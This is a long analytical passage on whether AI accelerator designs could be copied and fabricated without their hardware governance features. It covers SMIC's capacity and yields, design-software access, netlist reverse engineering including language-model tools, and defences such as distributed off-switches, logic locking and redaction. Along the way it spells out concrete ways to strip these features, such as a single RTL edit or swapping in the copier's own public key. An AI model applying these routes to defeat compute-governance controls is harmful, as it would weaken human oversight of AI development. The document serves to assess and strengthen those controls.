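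A mistake in stripping out a governance feature adds a respin only if the port would otherwise have worked. If the first chips have both a timing fault and a stripping fault, one respin can fix both, as long as the engineers can find them. However, porting the design and stripping the feature together makes faults harder to diagnose.

### Which fabs could make the chip

SMIC is the only foundry outside a US-led scheme that could realistically make a copied accelerator in late 2026. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can also make chips at this level, but they are based in places that would probably join the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) describes SMIC as the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic. SMIC is also the only domestic supplier of such logic for Huawei's and Cambricon's AI accelerators, so it already has experience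 with this kind of chip.

Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, and several companies linked to Huawei also hope to make chips at the 7-nanometre or even 5-nanometre level. But in February, Hua Hong was still expanding production at 28 and 22 nanometres, and the Huawei-linked companies were building pilot lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

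SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Patel and colleagues heard from sources in China in 2023 that SMIC's N+2 process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on comparable processes. They called this hearsay, but thought clean-looking transistors and consistent performance between phones supported it. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), a short article on a Russian trade site, mentioned a rumour that only 30% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work.

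These figures may be consistent with each other. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. With *D* at 0.14, a 660-square-millimetre die has a yield of about 40%, and a die that fills the whole exposure has a yield of about 30%. The rumour doesn't specify a die size, so the match could be a coincidence.

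A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 of the smaller dies or 60 of the larger ones. At these yields, each wafer would provide enough defect-free dies for about 16 split H100s or 18 reduced ones. The number could be higher, because some defective dies are still usable. Nvidia switches on only 132 of the H100's 144 computing units, which lets it sell dies with a few faulty units.

An order of 100,000 accelerators would then take around 6,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis uses an illustrative price of $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer at a leading foundry. At that price, the wafers would cost about $100 million, or $1,000 per accelerator. This excludes high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which the copier would also have to obtain. SMIC may charge less per wafer, since its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in August that its prices were still well below the industry leaders'.

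Estimates of SMIC's output vary. In February, Nikkei estimated that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, while SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC alone would make nearly 50,000 a month on advanced processes in 2025. Tom's Hardware, which reported both figures, also cited a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 a month for all Chinese production at 28 nanometres and below. That range includes older processes, so it supports the lower figure. On either the Nikkei or the SemiAnalysis estimate, 6,000 wafers is less than a month's output.

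The difficulty would be securing production capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand. That figure includes its older processes, and Zhao attributed the surge mostly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how much capacity is spare at 7 nanometres. The pressure had not eased by November, when Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported another record quarter and said demand for AI-related chips such as specialty memory and controllers had grown faster than SMIC expected.

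A private copier would have to outbid companies with home-grown accelerators for wafers. A copier with the Chinese government's support might not have to, if the state decides who gets the wafers, as MForum.ru expects. Either way, the copy would use wafers that could otherwise go to Huawei or Cambricon.

Capacity should increase, but perhaps not as fast as planned. According to Nikkei, China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. But Zhao said in early 2026 that SMIC had bought some important machines and might not be able to use them that year because it lacked the accompanying equipment.

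The chips would also use more electricity. Lee reports that SMIC's process is still significantly less efficient than those of its global competitors, which matters more in a data centre full of 700-watt processors than in a phone. Patel and colleagues were more impressed in 2023, when they found that the same Arm processor core performed about as well on SMIC's N+2 process as on a Samsung 4-nanometre process. However, they attributed part of that result to Samsung's poor yield, and it does not show how N+2 compares with TSMC's processes.

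### Design software and process design kits

Porting a design requires electronic design automation (EDA) software, which American companies dominate and the US government restricts. When AI hardware policy researchers Richardson and Aarne examined how well those restrictions work for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the leading Chinese supplier, Empyrean, offered a complete set of tools only for 28-nanometre chips. Huawei nevertheless developed 7-nanometre chips with restricted American software in 2023.

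Richardson and Aarne considered whether Huawei had cracked the software, used licences it had bought before the rules changed, or obtained the software through shell companies and other intermediaries. They thought intermediaries were the most likely route and cracking the least likely, partly because suppliers could sue Huawei in foreign markets. They concluded that the controls were more likely to inconvenience Chinese chip designers than to stop them.

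The process design kit can help a fab detect pirated design software. Richardson and Aarne estimate that a fab such as TSMC updates its kit about once a month. The updates verify the customer's software licence, and the fab usually supports only the latest version, so it would notice a customer with pirated software. This works only if the fab enforces the licence. SMIC issues the kits for its own processes, so if it agreed to make a copied chip, it could supply the kit and ignore the licence. The copier would still need software that works with that kit.

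Richardson and Aarne's account covers controls up to 2023 and relies partly on Chinese forum posts and an anonymous industry source. Later restrictions could have made foreign design software harder to get, and better Chinese software could have reduced the need for it. The strictest controls they describe concern a newer kind of transistor that SMIC's 7-nanometre process doesn't use. Huawei's Kirin 9030 is better evidence for 2026, because it shows that at least one Chinese company still has tools good enough to design for SMIC's latest process. A small group of thieves without Huawei's contacts could find the software a much bigger obstacle.

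### Secret fabs and open ones

One could object that all of this is unlikely because nobody could build a fab for illicit chips without being caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a similar argument about international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with human extinction risks, examine which parts of an agreement would become impossible to enforce as dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

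They argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and that this will probably hold for some years. The supply chain is also very concentrated. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV machines. If the computing needed for dangerous AI fell far enough, simpler fabs, which are easier to hide, would become useful. Even then, they expect hidden data centres to be a more urgent problem, because these would be smaller and harder to detect than a fab.

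The claim about covert fabs is plausible, although it comes with no estimate of how small a useful fab could be. SMIC's experience partly supports the claim, since the company operates openly, with customers and government backing, and still has trouble getting all the machines it needs.

SMIC doesn't have to hide its fabs, because the United States has no authority to inspect or close them. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme halts production at fabs that inspectors cannot track, but their analysis deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Sovereignty is the main problem when a fab is in a country that has not joined the scheme. The United States can restrict the equipment and software that SMIC's fabs buy, which raises the cost of every advanced chip made there, whether or not the chip has a governance block.

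An open fab also makes individual orders harder to detect. Outsiders may be able to estimate how many wafers SMIC processes, but they cannot tell which designs are on them. Making 100,000 copied accelerators would take less than a month's worth of SMIC's advanced wafers, so SMIC could spread the work over a year among other customers' orders. The first outward sign might be the finished chips in a data centre.

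## Removing a feature that stands apart from the core logic

A governance block is easiest to strip when it is a separate module that connects to the rest of the chip through only a few signals. Petrie's licence checker roughly fits this description, since each copy acts on the logic next to it through an enabling line. Stripping such a block involves finding it, changing the design so that the block no longer restricts the chip, repairing whatever depended on it, and testing the result. The added cost of stripping, *R*, is the cost of these four jobs plus the risk of a mistake that leads to a respin.

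Nobody has published how long this work takes on an accelerator. The comparison below is an inference from how engineers normally design chips and from research on much smaller circuits.

| Job | With RTL | With a netlist | With a layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Read the source | Work out which of the unnamed gates form the block | Extract a netlist, then do the same with the gates' positions as an extra clue |
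| Altering | Edit the source and let software rebuild the rest | Edit individual gates, or first recover RTL for that part | As for a netlist, or redraw part of the layout if the original fab's process is available |
| Repairing | Follow named signals to the circuits that use them | Follow unnamed signals | As for a netlist |
| Re-testing | Run the test suite, or compare the edited design with the original | Compare the two netlists, usually without the designer's tests | As for a netlist, plus a check that the extraction was correct |

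### With the RTL

Finding the block in the RTL should take days at most, since it is probably a named module. The edit may be only a few lines. Software then has to generate a new netlist and layout, but the copier needs those anyway to port the design.

Repairs could take longer, because a module that looks separate may still affect other functions. For example, a chip starts up its parts in a fixed order, and a later step might not begin until the licence checker has returned a result. A block that slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance probably acts through the circuits that set the clock speed. Those circuits may also protect the chip from overheating, so a careless edit could remove that protection too.

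The firmware may read the block's status and stop when it gets no answer. This is harder to fix if the copier has only the compiled firmware and not its source code. On a chip like the H100, which starts only with validly signed firmware, a copier who patches the firmware must also deal with the signature check. But anyone copying an accelerator has to get working firmware anyway, so only the extra changes needed to remove the block count towards *R*.

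Re-testing the stripped design is easier than testing a new chip, because the original design, when given a valid licence, behaves almost exactly as the stripped one should. Engineers can run both in simulation and look for differences. The designer's test suite would give them a ready set of inputs.

Suppose five engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, spend six months on all four jobs, for a total of $750,000. If stripping also raises the chance of a respin by five percentage points, and a respin costs $40 million including the delay, the expected cost rises by another $2 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that hidden mistakes could cost more than the engineers' pay. Even so, *R* would be small compared with the tens of millions of dollars the copier may have to spend on masks.

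### Why thousands of copies add little

The thousands of scattered copies in Petrie's design greatly increase *t*, the cost of tampering with each finished chip, but hardly change *R*. The RTL probably defines them as one module and uses it many times, so a single edit changes all of them.

This argument is also an inference, and no published experiment has tested it on a real accelerator. It would be weaker if the copies differed. A designer could use a script to generate thousands of variants, but someone who stole the script would again need to edit only the script. Even without it, variants with the same inputs and outputs would be easy to handle together.

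Truly different checkers would take more work to strip. If engineers wrote 20 versions, whoever strips them might need 20 edits, but the designer would have to write and test all 20 and accept the risk of a fault in any of them. Disabling a signature checker is probably less work than designing one, so variety alone would probably add more work for the designer than for the person stripping it. Connecting each version to the core logic in a different way would help more, but then the feature would no longer stand apart from that logic.

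The argument is also weaker if the stripper has only a flattened netlist, which no longer shows the boundaries between modules. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) explains that design software can make similar operations look very different at the gate level, because it merges logic across module boundaries and duplicates gates to meet timing limits. Ten thousand identical modules could therefore become many slightly different groups of gates, and the stripper would need a way to recognise them all.

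### How well people can read a netlist

Copying a netlist doesn't require understanding it, so the whole cost of reading one counts towards *R*.

*An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest published experiment to stripping. Eight students and one expert were asked to remove a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a designer prove that someone has copied a circuit, from a netlist of 4,653 components with no names or module boundaries. The students had just finished a 14-week course, and the researchers had picked them for their high marks. All nine participants succeeded, the students in a little over four hours on average and the expert in 2 hours and 42 minutes.

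The students spent about 12% of their time finding 50 components that might contain the watermark, 58% working out which 30 did, and the remaining 30% removing it. They wrote scripts that handled the components together, which supports the argument that extra copies of a structure need not add much work once someone can recognise it, even in a flattened netlist.

But the task was easier than stripping an accelerator. The participants had an error-free netlist and a published description of the watermark, and because a watermark only identifies the design, they had no start-up sequence or firmware to repair. The study shows that this kind of removal is possible, but with nine participants and one small circuit, an assessor can't use it to estimate how the time grows with the size of the design.

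Becker and colleagues suggest slowing attackers down with many structures that look alike, most of them decoys. *REVERSIM* (2023), a paper on software for studying how people reverse-engineer hardware, relays a related suggestion that experience may help attackers avoid some of the problems obfuscation causes but not others. Decoys seem less useful against stripping than against someone looking for a secret, because an attacker can remove them along with the real blocks. A decoy makes stripping harder only if the chip needs it for something else.

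The participants used HAL, an open-source program for exploring netlists that researchers in Bochum, Germany, released in 2019. It displays gates and their connections, simulates parts of a circuit, and lets users write scripts to search for patterns. In *HAL*, Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) count 23 academic publications that use the program, and say they have taught it to about 200 students and more than 150 professionals. The basic skills and tools are therefore available outside intelligence agencies. It is hard to know how much better those agencies are, because they and specialist companies keep most of their work private.

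Understanding a commercial design took far longer than removing the watermark. Klix and colleagues studied a small chip that controls vibration in the iPhone 7. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which loads its circuit from a file after manufacture, so the netlist was fairly easy to obtain. The netlist had only 5,046 gates, but working out the algorithm took months. The team had to record signals from a working phone and then needed a signal-processing expert to interpret their findings.

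They spent many of those months building reusable tools. With the improved tools, they recovered the function of another signal-processing circuit of about 1,000 gates in a few days. They also repeated one stage of the iPhone analysis in days instead of weeks. For a stripper, the first netlist could therefore take much more work than later ones.

Someone removing a feature does not need to understand an algorithm fully. But Klix and colleagues could not separate control logic, which decides what the circuit does next, from the logic that processes data, and that problem is directly relevant to removal. A licence checker affects the chip through control signals. If those signals have become mixed with the chip's other control logic, the checker may be easy to recognise but hard to remove cleanly.

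The wider research gives mixed guidance. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that full automation was still out of reach. Almost all the netlist analysis methods assumed a netlist without errors. That is unrealistic for a netlist recovered from images of a chip, but a thief with the designer's own file would have one. Some researchers had also tested their methods on netlists in which software had not merged logic across module boundaries, a simplification that would not help a thief.

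Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results for only seven of the papers, mostly because the necessary code or data had not been released for the others. An assessor should therefore be wary of any single claim that a tool can automatically identify the parts of a netlist. The review, the iPhone study, HAL and the watermark experiment also share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

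### What language models have changed

Two preprints from November 2026 suggest that reading small netlists no longer requires much human work. In the first, Efe and colleagues tested LOCA, a method that divides a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related registers (the circuit's storage elements). Language-model agents rewrite the pieces as RTL, and a separate program proves that each accepted rewrite behaves exactly like the original gates. Other agents then join and simplify the pieces.

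Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the whole RTL was provably equivalent to the netlist and contained at least 60% fewer basic logic operations. The second condition rules out gate-by-gate copies, which would pass the proof but be no easier to read. They tested 21 combinations of a language model and a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of them, while giving the model the whole netlist at once succeeded in 6. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, the median run cost less than one dollar for every circuit.

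Higher spending explains at most part of the improvement. On seven circuits, Haiku with LOCA succeeded in 62 of 70 runs. Without LOCA, but with the whole netlist, the same proof tool and a similar budget, it succeeded in 3 of 21. The gap was smaller for stronger models on five circuits that Efe and colleagues had held back from development. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 14 of 15 runs with LOCA and in 34 of 50 attempts without it.

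Some successes without LOCA may come from memorisation, since many of the test circuits are public. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered one public circuit from the whole netlist in four of five attempts, but failed all five times after the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour. Haiku with LOCA recovered the changed version every time. This matters for accelerators, whose RTL is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

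The researchers also asked Haiku to make a small change to two circuits of 520 and 629 gates. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when working from recovered RTL and in 7 of 10 when working from the netlist. Recovering RTL helped, but was often unnecessary for an edit of this size.

LOCA worked almost as well on netlists that had been altered without changing their function, for example by giving gates misleading names or changing how registers represent their values. It succeeded in 35 of 39 such runs. Obscuring a netlist in these ways would therefore do little to protect a governance block.

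Protection worked better when it depended on a secret that wasn't in the netlist. When the researchers added logic that needed an unknown key, LOCA recovered the locked circuit but not the original one. GPT-6.1-sol often guessed the key but couldn't confirm a guess without a working chip or the original design. Hiding what each type of gate computes also prevented a confirmed recovery. Even a circuit of 43 gates still had 379 possible interpretations. But a copier who doesn't know what the gates compute also can't choose equivalents from another fab's library, so hiding gate functions would obstruct the whole copy, not just the removal.

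The second preprint, *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower task. It used a language model to direct specialised analysis tools and recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits in a 2022 design contest. These were combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. A licence checker has to store its random number and remaining allowance, so RTLREX could not currently recover a complete one, though it might help recover its arithmetic.

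One of Tang and colleagues' circuits used the sum of two numbers unchanged up to 511, but treated a sum of 512 as −512. An interpretation that missed this would have looked right on many tests, so close checking matters. Tang and colleagues also criticise an earlier tool for reporting that two circuits matched whenever it ran out of time without finding a difference. Someone who trusted such a result could send a faulty design to the fab.

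### From small circuits to an accelerator

The largest circuit LOCA recovered had 20,794 gates and was based on part of an Intel 80386 processor. An earlier version of the method recovered it in one of two runs, at a median cost of about $25. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and one of four runs on it succeeded. The final version also failed in all three runs on a smaller, 3,375-gate circuit for DES, an old encryption standard, which suggests it may struggle to read the cryptographic parts of a governance block.

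An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which would make about 18 billion gates at Petrie's ratio of about 4.4 transistors per gate. Much of the chip is memory, but even if only a tenth of the transistors form logic gates, it has 1.8 billion gates, nearly 90,000 times as many as LOCA's largest recovery. At the same price per gate, one attempt to recover all 1.8 billion would cost about $2 million. The method might not work at all at that scale, so this estimate is less useful for predicting a real price than for showing that model fees are not the main obstacle.

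LOCA also assumes that the circuit runs on a single clock, but a large accelerator normally has many. Its final proofs cover the whole circuit and get harder as the circuit grows. An AI accelerator consists largely of multipliers, and Tang and colleagues note that circuits with many multipliers are also a problem for conventional proof tools.

But a stripper doesn't have to read the whole accelerator. Petrie's block has about 9,000 gates, less than half the size of LOCA's largest recovery and nearly twice the size of the final version's. Nobody has measured how hard it is to find those gates among a billion or more others and establish where the block ends. HAL can already search a netlist automatically for some kinds of encryption circuit. However, an accelerator has several legitimate uses for cryptography, so the search would leave candidates to examine, which is the stage that took most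 of the students' time. Stolen documents that describe the block would reduce the work considerably.

A layout helps somewhat with this search because design software tends to place connected gates close together. Karadağ and colleagues describe methods that use gates' positions to work out which ones belong to the same module. Extracting a netlist from a stolen layout file also avoids the errors that come from photographing a chip. An adversary who edited the layout itself at the original foundry would have to fit the change around what was already there.

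Someone working from a netlist would also struggle to confirm that they had removed everything. A stripped design might run perfectly in simulation because a licence checker they had missed still had some of its allowance left. If the allowance lasts one hour on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a test system running at one million cycles a second would take about 70 days to use it up. An engineer with the RTL could read the limit in the source and test the checker separately.

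## Ways of entangling the feature with the core logic

A separate governance block is easy to strip out, mainly because the rest of the chip works without it. A designer can try to prevent this through entanglement, making the chip's useful functions depend on the feature so that removing it damages them. The options range from a second processor next to an unmodified accelerator, which is barely entangled, to an accelerator whose layout lacks some of the logic it needs.

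How much an option adds to *R* depends largely on whether the adversary already knows what the circuit should do when permission is granted. If they know, they can build a circuit that always does it, so entanglement only adds labour. Otherwise, they can't make a working chip until they find the missing information or invent a substitute for it.

If a block lets the clock run only on licensed chips, anyone who reads the design can see that the clock should run. A circuit can instead combine its inputs with a 128-bit number that appears nowhere in the design files. The files then don't show which of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible circuits is the right one.

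| Design | What the adversary has to supply | What the designer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Ordinary parts in its place | An enclosure, a second supply chain to secure, and computing power for encryption |
| One block that gates a vital signal | The signal's permitted value | Very little area, but one fault can stop the chip |
| Thousands of distributed blocks | The permitted value at every block | About 0.5% of the transistors, a licence for each block, and more places for a fault |
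| Blocks that do useful work | A version of the work that needs no permission | The same, plus tighter timing and more testing |
| Functions that need a secret key | The key, or replacement functions | Extra gates and delay in the core, and a key to protect during testing and use |
| Functions left out of the layout | The missing configuration, or replacement functions | Larger and slower circuits, and a configuration to protect |

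Only the designs that use secret keys or missing functions leave out information a copier needs. The other four contain all of it, although someone with only a netlist may have trouble extracting it.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can sign reports about the chip's work and, optionally, enforce rules. For example, it could block the chip if nobody had installed a firmware update for three months. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

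Someone who has the accelerator's design can make the accelerator without the guarantee processor or the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain for both components, but someone copying the design wouldn't use that supply chain.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours a version in which the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the chip's main data path. Engineers could build the interlock into a replacement for the network card without knowing much about the accelerator's internals, so they could fit it to new accelerators quickly. But an accelerator that doesn't depend on the interlock will work just as well with an ordinary network card, so someone copying the chip would only have to supply one of those.

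The designer could instead put the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die. Petrie and Aarne argue that this would make it harder to divert chips before someone adds the processor, because the same masks would print both. However, anyone stripping the design would order new masks, so an on-die guarantee processor is another separate block to remove. Putting it on the die would also take longer to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

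High-bandwidth memory may be a better place for the feature. Petrie and Aarne consider it promising because every leading accelerator needs this memory and few companies can make it. If future memory stacks contained a governance block and did not work with unlicensed chips, a stolen accelerator design would not help the copier remove that block. The copier would have to find memory from a supplier outside the scheme or copy the memory too. Entangling the accelerator with a scarce part in this way might add more to the cost of a copy than entangling one piece of logic with another.

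The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more traffic it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations that an H100 can do each second. For the 900 billion bytes a second that its links to other processors can carry, the share is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

The same calculation gives about 11% for traffic to the H100's memory, at 3 trillion bytes a second, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. Dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions and 5% if regulation required it, so encrypting all memory traffic could be too expensive. Ansari calls the performance loss from passing all traffic through a guarantee processor an open question, and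 these estimates are only a partial answer because they leave out delay.

Encryption would stop a copied accelerator from joining a cluster of genuine flexHEG devices, because those devices would not accept its keys. But someone with thousands of copied chips can connect them to each other without encryption.

### One block that gates a vital signal

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme into three parts: a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. It treats secure boot, in which a chip doesn't start without authentic firmware, as an extreme throttling action.

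On a finished chip, an attacker could forge the licence, tamper with the meter or get around the throttling. Someone editing the design can ignore the licence and the meter, because only the throttling affects useful work. If the block outputs a single yes-or-no signal, anyone who finds that signal can easily tell which value means "permitted".

A feature built as a single block takes up very little chip area, and engineers can test it in one place. But a fault in that block could stop the whole chip, and someone with a finished chip might need only one successful physical edit to defeat the feature. Spreading the feature over many blocks helps protect against that attack.

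### Petrie's embedded off-switch

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each accelerator, each able to stop a nearby piece of logic. The design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a covert non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Petrie also considers states, which may be involved in designing and manufacturing the chips.

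Each block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. A licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance if the authoriser has signed it for the block's latest nonce (a random number used only once). While the allowance is zero, the block halts its "essential logic", a simple function that the chip cannot do without.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building. An owner could reuse an old licence only if a nonce repeated. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences per block design. The probability that a new 128-bit nonce matches one already used would be about 10⁻²⁵.

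At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks come to 0.4 billion transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie uses the same percentage for the blocks' share of chip area. That figure is approximate, because designers can pack memory more tightly than most logic, but it would have to be far off for the blocks to take up much of the chip.

Ansari doubts that this budget leaves room for protection against voltage disturbance and power analysis, based on smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection takes up area and design effort. But the objection about leaked secrets mostly applies to variants of the block that store secret keys. The main design stores only a public key, so measuring its power use would not reveal a secret. Even if the extra protection tripled the size of every block, the blocks would take up 1.5% of the transistors in total.

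The variants are there in case one mechanism fails. One replaces random nonces with a block identifier and a counter, which need about 2,000 one-time-programmable bits for daily licences over five years. Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the public-key method. A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, guessing them would take about a year.

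Petrie also suggests making several different layouts from the same RTL. This would hinder someone physically editing finished chips and could slow someone who has only a netlist. But someone with the RTL could ignore the different layouts, because one edit to the RTL would still change every block of the same type.

The owner has to collect nonces from all the blocks and return a licence to each. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes. This seems to fit a chip with about 1,000 blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 128 bits would take 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small, but operators of data centres with no internet connection may object to sending out random-looking data. Allowances reset at power-on, so after a power cut every chip needs new licences before it can work. Licences that last several days would help during a network failure, but not if the chips also lost power.

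### What audits miss, and the key in the design

Petrie recognises that someone could add a backdoor during design or manufacture. As a defence, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a statistical sample of the finished chips. This could catch an approved fab that secretly altered the blocks.

Auditing the design and sampling chips from the approved fab would not catch a stripped version made at another fab, because the audited design and the sampled chips would both be genuine. Inspectors would have to sample chips from the data centre that used the copies. With that access, they might notice that the chips came from a different manufacturing process before they looked for missing blocks.

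The trust anchor (the key against which a chip checks permissions) is a more basic problem. Petrie builds the authoriser's public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it after manufacture. This protects a finished chip, but someone who controls the design can change any constant in it. A copier could substitute their own public key and sign their own licences. All the blocks would then work as intended, but with the copier as the authoriser. The copier would not need to remove a block or understand the logic it controls, so entangling the blocks with that logic would add almost nothing to *R*.

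A designer could scatter many keys across the chip or disguise them, which would make more work for a copier. The designer could also use a key's digits elsewhere in the chip, so that changing them would break another function. But a public key isn't secret, and a copier could keep the original digits wherever another function needed them.

Secret keys that the manufacturer programs into the chip after fabrication do not solve this. In Petrie's shared-key variant, the design files contain no key, but the copier's fab can program its own keys. The copier can then act as the authoriser, because the block only checks whether a response matches the key it holds. A missing secret hinders stripping only if the chip's useful functions need that particular value.

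### Blocks that do useful work

If a block only enables or disables its neighbour, a copier can disconnect the block and keep the neighbour. Petrie therefore has the blocks do some of the chip's work. For example, a block might perform additions, or act as a switch that routes a data packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Deleting that block would also delete the switch, and packets would stop reaching their destinations.

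Petrie suggests placing the switch's transistors next to the security logic, so that anyone who tampers with one risks damaging the other. This is less useful against someone who edits the RTL, because changing one line of text does not damage the next. The copier would have to supply a switch that routes packets without checking the allowance, but the routing rule is already in the design because a licensed chip has to follow it.

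The designer could choose more complicated work, or different work for each block, but would again put in most of the effort, since the copier only needs to preserve what is already there. If the copier has only a netlist, the balance of effort could be more favorable to the designer, especially if software had merged the check with the work. Klix and colleagues found with the iPhone chip that control logic can be difficult to separate from the logic that processes data. Useful work probably adds most to *R* when the adversary has only a netlist or layout, and much less when they have the RTL.

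The designer has to place these blocks carefully because they may delay the signals that pass through them. Petrie suggests putting them where signals can arrive later without slowing the chip. But a copier might find it easier to rebuild functions there for the same reason. Engineers would have to test that each block works with a licence, stops without one, and resumes correctly when a new licence arrives.

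The blocks could also stop legitimate users. If blocks fail, an honest owner gets faulty results, just as an attacker who leaves some blocks active would. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure that year. At one in 100,000, the figure would be almost 10%. These rates are invented, but they show how reliable each block has to be. Petrie expects the usual methods for checking chip components to control this risk. They should help, but thousands of circuits designed to stop the chip will need more careful checking than most components.

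Manufacturing defects would be a smaller concern. Adding 0.5% to the area of an H100 would take about 4 square millimetres. At 0.07 defects per square centimetre, half the rate that Patel and colleagues reported for SMIC, defects in that extra area would spoil about 0.3% of dies. The designer could reduce that loss by putting blocks inside computing units that the chip can switch off.

### Functions that need a secret key

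Logic locking adds key inputs to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right secret key. The designer can leave the key out of the RTL, netlist and layout it sends out, and the manufacturer or the governance block loads it later. A wrong key corrupts the computation itself, so there is no yes-or-no result for a copier to override, as there would be with a password check.

Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses (tiny connections that can be closed once and never reopened) across the accelerator, which would function only if they were in a specific pattern. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the chip would close many of them and destroy itself. The feature works as a check if the required pattern is "all open", since a copier can leave the antifuses open. It works as a lock if the pattern is secret and determines how the core logic works,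 since the copier then has to discover it.

The choice of function to lock matters as much as the size of the key. Any competent chip engineer knows what a multiplier should compute, for example, so a copier who couldn't unlock one could design another. This would take time, and the new multiplier might be slower. An undocumented scheme for scheduling work or moving data between memories would be harder to replace, but the replacement doesn't have to match the original exactly if the copier only needs the chips to work with each other. To withhold something useful, the designer has to lock a function that the copier needs and can't recover or replace.

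Recovering it may be possible. Researchers have broken many locking schemes, often by comparing a locked design with a working chip.

Stealing the key may be easier still. Chips made from the same masks have the same logic, so they normally need the same key values to compute correctly, even if each chip encrypts its stored values differently. One leaked key would unlock every copy of the design. Petrie and Aarne found the same weakness in a plan to encrypt either the firmware or the settings an accelerator needs to run, using a key that tampering would destroy. A sophisticated adversary would need to obtain the firmware only once, and one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

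The extra gates and key storage add to the designer's costs, and gates on the chip's slowest signal paths also reduce its speed. To test the chips, the factory needs either the key or tests that work without it. Giving the key to a factory or test company creates another place it could be stolen from. A damaged key bit could also be worse than a failed off-switch, because the chip might keep running and produce wrong answers.

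### Functions left out of the layout

In redaction, the designer replaces part of the circuit in the layout with reprogrammable logic. After manufacture, someone loads a configuration that makes this logic perform the missing function. A thief who has the layout can see that a function is missing and which signals go in and out, but not what the function does. A thief with the full RTL may still find the function there, so the designer also has to keep its source code separate from the rest.

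O'Gara and colleagues suggest reprogrammable logic for a different reason. If key parts of AI chips varied, an adversary who defeated one design could attack only a fraction of all chips. This variety is useful when the adversary wants to unlock chips that many other people own. It adds little against someone who strips the feature before fabrication, because they need only one working design to make as many copies as the fab can produce. Reprogrammable logic helps against stripping because it keeps the configuration out of the layout.

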